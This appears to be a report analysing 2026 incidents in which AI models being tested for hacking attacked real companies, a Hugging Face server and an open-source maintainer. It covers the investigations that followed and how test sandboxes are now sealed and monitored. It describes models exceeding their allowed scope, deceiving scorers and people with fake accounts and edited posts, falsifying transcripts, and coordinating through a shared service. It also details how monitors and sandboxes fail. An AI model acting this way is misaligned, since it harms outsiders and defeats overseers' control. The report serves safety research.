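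The staged disclosure also affected how officials responded. On 7 August a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta about its sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for testing models with reduced safeguards. The questions were reasonable, and the letter mentioned Irregular's misconfiguration. But if the senator had known that it affected four developers, she might have asked all of them, and Irregular, the same questions.

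Google could have shortened the delay without Irregular's help. It learned of the break-ins at the end of July, made sure the three companies knew, and decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). If the model took nothing and the victims knew, Google had arguably done what it owed them. But the public had an interest in knowing how many developers the fault had affected, and Google and Irregular were best placed to provide that information.

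The events of July are a good argument for disclosing such incidents even when the harm seems small. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That review uncovered the fault at Irregular, and within eight days of OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate break-in by OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI had notified only Hugging Face, the connection in Irregular's environments might have stayed open for longer.

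### Four developers and one tester

Irregular's position as a supplier to all four developers turned one company's mistake into an industry-wide problem. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of leaving a network open in a given year. If four developers use four independent testers, the probability that the fault affects all four is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

If they share one tester and use the same environments, the probability is 0.1, a thousand times higher. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases, so sharing a tester doesn't increase the expected number of incidents. But it makes them happen together, and the developers and the tester then all have to investigate at once.

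Sharing a tester also had an advantage in July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and had told the others by the end of the month. If each developer had used a different tester, Anthropic's discovery would have given its competitors only a general warning, and each would have had to find its own fault. But none of Irregular's customers had found the open connection in the previous six months, so having several large customers did not guarantee that one of them would check.

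A shared tester can also interrupt several developers' work when it has to stop testing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that after the incidents, Irregular disabled the affected test and cut off internet access for all the models it tests. This made tests that need internet access unavailable to all its customers at once. A source told Semafor that Irregular would not restore access until it had a new process for containing models.

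Outside specialists disagreed about how hard the fault would have been to prevent. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and thought testers probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's view fits these incidents better, because nothing blocked the models from reaching the internet. Fredrikson's is more relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI had restricted the network and its models still got out.

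## How far the test environment was to blame and how far the model

A closed network would have prevented every break-in through Irregular's environments, but it would not have changed how the models behave when they encounter a real company. That behaviour also matters outside testing, because many agents need the internet for ordinary work. Anthropic and UK AISI reran parts of their own incidents in simulation to find out how much of the behaviour came from the test setup.

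### Two explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that a setup error misled a model that was following its instructions. Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access and did not list which systems the model could attack, so a convincing company website looked like part of the exercise. Many of the model's training tasks had taken place in simulations, where it would have been correct to assume that nothing was real. A security consultant whose client supplied the wrong address would make a similar mistake.

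The other explanation is that the models tend to press on with a task regardless of harm, and the open connection gave them an opportunity. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may favour models that keep trying when they should stop. The clearest support for this explanation in Irregular's tests comes from Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. A false belief that everything was simulated therefore cannot explain the attack.

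The explanations predict different behaviour. If a false statement misled the model, the model should stop when it gets good evidence that a target is real, and it should interpret that evidence the same way whether or not it is in the middle of a task. Different models given the same instructions should make much the same mistake. If the model is disposed to press on, it should continue as the evidence mounts and favour conclusions that let it continue. Models with different training should then do this at different rates, and the same model should cause trouble in environments with quite different faults.

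### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model it called highly persistent. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

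The test environment had several faults. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them installed software through the same internal service, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began using the service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not stop them quickly.

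These faults explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not the methods they chose. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

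The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Some also developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, and METR found small-scale use of this trick in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A model that misunderstands its surroundings has little reason to falsify the record of its work, so the model's disposition explains this behaviour much better than the test environment does.

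However, the figure of 700 does not represent 700 independent decisions, because agents that arrived later found a board already full of advice on cheating, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which suggests that fewer would have done so if every task had been solvable. METR's counts are also approximate, because it had to use AI agents to read most of the material and said they were often unreliable.

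### The attack during UK AISI's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and ran the tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, some of them against real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

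In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted a harmful change to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour.

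Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). This difference favours the model's disposition as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

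UK AISI's setup had faults too. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within its scope. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people, and nobody had built real-time monitoring of the agents. But UK AISI found that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Mythos 5 used a similar attack in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. That error could explain the attack there, but not the one in UK AISI's tests, where the model was meant to have access.

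### Why Anthropic withdrew its July judgement

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, relying mainly on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real systems by mistake. Press reports repeated this as fact. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, described the model as uploading its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation".

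By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It had disclosed the incidents quickly, before running the experiments that could test those statements.

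Anthropic calls the two alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A model shows biased reasoning when it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It shows recklessness when it keeps trying to complete a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. Fable 5, for instance, had described price fixing as unethical and then rationalised doing it in a simulated business.

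To test for bias, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

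This comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its operator should discount a single sign of reality, but the signs should add up. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet. The odds that the internet is real become

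(1 ÷ 99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10 to 1

Signs that an environment is real are not fully independent, since a very good simulation would produce many of them together. Even so, over more than 1,800 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning moved away from the possibility that the systems were real. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the malicious package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

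The rate of acknowledgements returned to about 40% after a later compaction, in which software replaces a model's long history with a summary so that the model can keep working. This suggests that the model's record of its actions helped sustain its claim that nothing was real. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often, 27% compared with 13%, when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

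Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's activations. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, a tool that translates activations into text produced a description suggesting the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, so the evidence supports biased reasoning more than deliberate lying.

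### Anthropic's reruns with altered evidence

If the model had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. To test this, Anthropic cut the transcripts at important moments, altered what the model had just seen, and had it continue from that point many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the responses of the systems under attack. The table gives the main results for three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents.

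| Model | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real, shown as it is about to commit to its plan | Says the target may be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acts outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the host is live on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route, though 22% of reruns look for a simulated one |
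| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | Acts against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner on the company's system forbidding access | Acts in 23%, nearly always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | Never acts |
| Research model | Signs that the company is fictional | Never stops within ten turns, compared with 5.5% without the change |
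| Research model | Statement that the target is real, inserted into its own reasoning | Always stops |

Mythos 5 fits the disposition explanation best. The new evidence changed what it wrote about the target but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence allowed no other interpretation, which still shows some sensitivity to harm.

The setup explanation works better for Opus 4.7. It understood that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, and a clear notice usually corrected that assumption. Its mistake was still reckless, because in Anthropic's reruns of key moments its reasoning raised the question of permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked it who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had no such permission.

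The research model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it was told it could abandon its task. Its simulated target had shut down automatically during the run, leaving it nothing legitimate to attack. When Anthropic reran the task with an instruction that the model could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing the target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task eight times, but its command did not work. A working way to abandon the task might have prevented both models' break-ins, even with the internet connection open.

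If the research model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, the probability that it would stop within 300 turns would be

1 − 0.945³⁰ ≈ 0.82

But if it tends to repeat the same choice, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would make Mythos 5 stop. It stopped 90% of the time when a message telling it to stay within scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message. Anthropic thinks this tendency to keep going may also have influenced how the model interpreted new evidence, and saw the same pattern in the other two transcripts. An instruction at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns may therefore have little effect by the time it becomes relevant.

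These reruns begin partway through a transcript that already contains the model's earlier choices, so they may overstate what it would do from a fresh start. The inserted evidence may also look unnatural, and other models graded most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, because grading errors would probably affect all conditions in the same way.

### UK AISI's replay

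UK AISI designed its replay to find out how much evidence Mythos 5 would need before it left the maintainer alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. They edited a compaction summary of its work so far to replace words such as "persona", which had misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

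The researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and a simulator supplied the responses so that the model could not reach anyone. They ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels of added evidence. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within scope.

After the researchers added about four factual statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, which should have made an explicit prohibition unnecessary, it continued the attack in every attempt. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 attempts (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

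Like Mythos 5, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently continued attacks that they said would harm a real person. This gap between answers and actions depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but at most slight in the others.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on one, when that should have been a reason to stop.

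Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of bias. It is not conclusive, because the researchers built their list from arguments they had already seen in the models' answers, and they used another model to classify the answers.

The replay has other limits. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and every attempt started from a summary in which the attack was already under way. The prohibition was also in that summary of the model's past work, and it may carry less weight there than in the model's instructions, where operators would normally put it. The replay is strong evidence that Mythos 5 persists with an attack it has begun, but it cannot measure how often the model would begin one.

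### Replicas built from the start

Both organisations built new scenarios to study how often models begin such attacks. Anthropic used a model as an automated auditor, which simulated the surrounding computers and people and tried to bring out bad behaviour. In its main replica, the task could not be solved within the permitted scope, but the model being tested could reach a realistic simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

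In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. Anthropic also gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. UK AISI wrote 100 hacking scenarios and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table compares the four models that have all three results.

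| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's replica | Attempted sandbox escape | Malicious delivery in UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate in each column. All the models in a column faced similar situations, so the environment alone cannot explain the difference. Mythos 5 stands out less among a wider set of models, since the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox in 70% of runs. In UK AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code 32% of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did.

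The rates are much less certain than the comparison. Opus 5 caused severe harm in almost a third of runs in Anthropic's replica but delivered malicious code in only 1% of UK AISI's runs. The two organisations counted different outcomes, and Anthropic's auditor adapted its scenario to provoke the model. Nobody knows how often users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits, so neither organisation's figures can be used to predict how often models will attack outsiders in ordinary use.

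A more basic problem is that a replica is also a simulation. In every run of Anthropic's replica in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had first described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after describing the environment as a simulation. These descriptions were correct, so it is hard to distinguish the harmful runs from reasonable behaviour by a model that has recognised that nobody can be hurt.

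Models can also behave better because they recognise that their alignment is being tested. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Some of the apparent improvement after Mythos 5 may therefore come from models recognising tests better. Noticing the simulation may make a model look more dangerous than it is, while noticing the purpose of the test may make it look safer than it is, and researchers cannot assume that these errors cancel out.

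Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Models have said this while acting on the real internet, so the statement does not reliably indicate what they would do to a real target. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. This evidence is a good reason not to dismiss the replica results, but it does not show that the measured rates are accurate.

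### Possible causes in training

If the disposition explanation is right, something in training should account for the difference between Mythos 5 and other models. Anthropic found no single cause, but it found one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure and respecting the obstacle. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them more usable, and Anthropic released it.

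Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The test used 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, so the result supports a link between training and bias but does not show that the exercises would have prevented the attacks.

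Faulty training environments may have contributed as well. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or program was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks that couldn't be solved as intended because of errors in the environment. In one case the model used a colleague's payment card, saying it was "a sandbox anyway". The rate fell during training, which is evidence against the simple theory that training increasingly rewarded this behaviour.

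A model's training may also have an influence. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. Training can reward cheating when a task is impossible or its scoring is easy to fool, so carelessly built training environments may help produce models that cause trouble when a later environment is also badly built.

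### Dividing the blame

The two explanations are compatible, and the blame cannot be split into shares that add up to 100%. An outsider comes to harm only if the environment leaves a route open and the model uses it:

P(attack on an outsider) = P(open route) × P(model attacks, given an open route)

Suppose testers leave a route open in 10% of test rounds, and the model attacks through an open route in 60% of those rounds. The probability of an attack in any given round is then 6%. Closing nine-tenths of the open routes reduces it to 0.6%, and so does replacing the model with one that attacks a tenth as often. A single fault can raise both probabilities. For example, an impossible task can lead a model to look for new routes and make it more likely to use them.

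Anthropic and UK AISI accept versions of this view. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but says that its models should behave well when other protections fail. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. UK AISI's principle should come first in making a test safe, because testers can check a network more reliably than they can check how a model tends to behave. The model's tendencies matter more in deciding whether to release it, since customers will use it in environments that no tester has checked.

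Setup errors explain much of what Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 did, though neither model was careful enough about permission. They explain much less of Mythos 5's behaviour, which persisted when researchers corrected its information. In the Hugging Face attack, impossible tasks gave the agents a motive and a shared service gave them the means, but they knew they were going beyond their task.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Evidence |
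|---|---|---|
| Environment: open internet connection that contradicted the prompt | Irregular's environments | Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures describe the mismatch |
| Environment: unclear limits on targets | Irregular's environments; UK AISI | Forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns; UK AISI had not ruled out deceiving people |
| Environment: impossible or broken tasks | OpenAI; two of Anthropic's incidents; some UK AISI runs | METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks |
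| Environment: no working way to give up | Research model and early Opus 4.6 | The research model always quit when Anthropic offered a way out soon after its target shut down |
| Environment: shared service between supposedly isolated agents | OpenAI | METR traced more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Environment: inadequate monitoring during runs | Irregular's environments; UK AISI; probably OpenAI | Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months; UK AISI had only general monitoring; OpenAI's agents communicated for days |
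| Model: biased reasoning | Mythos 5 and, less severely, the research model | Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw signs of reality in 79% of outputs, compared with 1% during the incident; its invalid arguments in UK AISI's replay all favoured continuing |
| Model: recklessness | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's agents | Mythos 5 continued in all 25 attempts with 16 added statements; Opus 4.7 attacked a company it called real; OpenAI's agents knew the attack was out of scope |
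| Model: deception in pursuit of the task | Mythos 5 at UK AISI; OpenAI's agents | Mythos 5 created fake accounts and disguised its posts; METR found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated |

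## How test environments are sealed and monitored

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it says it follows them too. Before July it relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, so one wrong setting was enough to expose outsiders. The rules add further layers, which apply from when the sandbox is built to when a run that goes wrong has to be stopped.

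### The network and the keys

Under the rules, a sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, which runs on the developer's computers. This closes the route models used to leave Irregular's environments.

A closed network gives less protection against a model that can break out of it. OpenAI's models got out in July through the internal server that supplied their software packages. A sandbox built to Anthropic's rules would have no connection to such a server, so testers would have to install the necessary software beforehand.

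The type of sandbox also affects how hard it is to escape. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs from one another but share the kernel, the core of the host machine's operating system. The Stack explains that a flaw in the kernel could therefore expose the host. A small virtual machine is harder to escape because it has its own kernel. OpenAI made such virtual machines compulsory in the affected research environment after the attack. It is also adding two layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the larger group of computers the sandbox belongs to. An unknown flaw could still defeat any one of these barriers, but a model would have to get through several.

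API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, must stay outside the environment. For example, a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and attach it to each request, so the agent never sees it. This would have helped METR in March, when an attacker obtained a key by asking an agent for it. At OpenAI, many sandboxes used the same credential for the package server. Agents used it to leave one another messages, and later combined it with a flaw in the server to gain administrator access. OpenAI has stopped giving new research workloads this credential. Testers cannot secure keys that other people have left in public, however. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

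### Checks before the test starts

Irregular's connection stayed open for about half a year, although a single attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox could have revealed it. Anthropic now requires partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. They supervise the model closely and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

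Anthropic recommends long trials because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in one of every 10,000 runs. The probability of seeing this at least once in 3,000 trial runs is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so a few thousand clean runs are weak evidence that such a behaviour is absent. In Irregular's tests, the rare behaviour was a model attacking someone through an open network connection. The connection itself is there in every run, so checking the network takes far less work than waiting for a model to misuse it. Telling the model to escape also helps, since a model trying to escape should find a weakness more often than one busy with another task.

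These checks can miss flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face. In early July it repaired the package server after a break-in by its agents. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by a new route the next day.

A check can also go out of date. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks that a long task creates new risks as it proceeds, and that testers should reassess whether to continue each time the model gains a new capability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A fictional company's name can become unsafe too, because anyone can register a matching domain after the designers have checked the name. Irregular plans to repeat its name checks before each run.

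Testers must also confirm that the task is solvable in principle, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides strong evidence of this. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board.

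This rule conflicts with the purpose of the hardest tests, which is to find out whether a model can do things that nobody has done before. Testers can easily confirm that a task is solvable if they planted the solution, but not if nobody has solved it yet. A solvable task can also break during a run, as happened when the target of Anthropic's research model shut down. Models therefore also need a safe way to give up. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

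### Limits written as instructions

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not specify which systems the model could attack. The new rules require every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic also advises testers to write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

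A prompt's claim that the model has no internet access becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. A model that then finds a working connection may explain the contradiction by deciding that the internet is simulated. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not the connection works. The model doesn't have to judge whether the websites it can see are real, which Mythos 5 did badly, because it should leave them alone in either case.

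After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the company's infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software. OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Written limits can also have gaps. UK AISI's, for example, did not rule out deceiving people. Even a clear limit can lose much of its effect within a few turns, as happened in Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5. Testers therefore need a way to stop a model that ignores its instructions.

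### Monitoring during a run

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now requires partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and should alert a human and end any run that goes beyond it.

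Ordinary security alarms are poorly suited to monitoring these tests because they react to techniques a model in a hacking test is supposed to use, such as scanning a network or stealing credentials. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of the attacks it has assigned. Staff may also fail to act on a correct alarm. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected scanning in the research environment. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call team nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The warning may have looked less serious because the purpose of the test was hacking. The agents carried on, and a week later their activity made the package server unavailable.

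A permitted attack and a forbidden one may use the same technique, so the monitor has to tell them apart by their targets. This is simple in a sealed sandbox, where any attempt to reach an outside address is a violation. It is harder if the model has internet access, because the monitor must then judge every destination. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when something accesses them. These should raise few false alarms if testers place them where no permitted attack would go.

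False alarms matter because real violations are rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 in July. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms. Even if it caught all six bad runs, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss them all. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks.

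A monitor that checks every action needs a much lower error rate. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in the run in which it published its malicious package. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of that length would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

If every alarm ended the run, testers would lose about a sixth of runs this long. Hard tasks tend to need the longest runs, so counting interrupted runs as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

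Anthropic and OpenAI respond to alarms differently. Anthropic's classifier blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company was still developing automatic shutdown.

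A thirty-minute delay may be too long when an action affects outsiders. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in about an hour. Immediate blocking is safer for anything that leaves the sandbox. Activity inside it may be able to wait for a human decision, because a delay there does less harm.

Both companies tested their new monitors on records of their own incidents. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but both companies already knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor. Staged violations of many kinds would be a better test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, testers would need to stage about 300, and the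 monitor would need to catch every one.

### Review after a run

Reviewing transcripts can reveal incidents that everyone missed at the time, such as the January break-in by the early Opus 4.6. But reviewing a sample is not enough when bad runs are rare. If Anthropic had read a random 10% of its transcripts, the probability of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

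A wider review can also find faults before they cause harm. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

The reviewer can be misled, however. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run. It caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Comparing network records with the permitted targets would avoid this weakness because it doesn't rely on the model's explanations. Neither method can undo the harm, but both give the developer a chance to warn the victims.

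### What the four organisations changed

The table compares the arrangements behind the incidents with the changes each organisation has described.

| Organisation | Arrangements behind the incidents | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Relied largely on the environment's configuration; usually reviewed a sample of transcripts | Live blocking, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, rules for partners, no live web access in internal evaluations |
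| OpenAI | No direct internet access, but a shared package server; reasoning monitors not running on these tests | Virtual machines, two layers of network control, compulsory monitoring of reasoning, 30-minute rule |
| Irregular | Internet connection open by mistake; company names checked when designing a test | Internet access cut off, name checks before each run, more manual review, a team to challenge its own safety assumptions |
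| UK AISI | Internet access on by default; only general security monitoring | Internet access no longer standard |

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their changes in the most detail. Some of OpenAI's changes were still in progress in August, including tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. Irregular said several of its changes were still planned.

Anthropic restricted web access after further problems in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered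 the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This goes further than Anthropic's August rules, which were written for hacking tests and allow exceptions. The wider restriction makes sense because a model can submit a real form during almost any test that uses the web. But it does not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where some of the October cases occurred.

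In August Irregular promised an open white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access. A web search in early December 2026 did not find the paper, though Irregular may have shared a draft privately. The search also found no common standard adopted by the developers and testers. Anthropic's rules are the closest substitute, but they apply only to organisations that test Anthropic's models.

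### The price of a closed network

Irregular cut off internet access after the incidents, Semafor reported, although it still considers controlled access critical for some tests. According to Anthropic, UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both testers have accepted less realistic tests for now to make testing safer.

OpenAI lets its high-risk workloads access the web only through a service that supplies stored web content, and only if a specific task needs it. A model can then look things up without contacting the websites themselves, but the service must be unable to send anything out. In May, OpenAI's agents used the company's web-caching service to create files on Hugging Face. Other research work can fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case.

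Less realistic tests also carry a safety risk, because a developer that underestimates a model may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Testers can reduce this risk by putting documents and tools in the sandbox, or by treating the offline score as a minimum. But if a model with internet access alters an outside database, the database's owners have no similar way to reduce the harm, and they never agreed to take part in the test. This is a good reason to keep internet access off by default.

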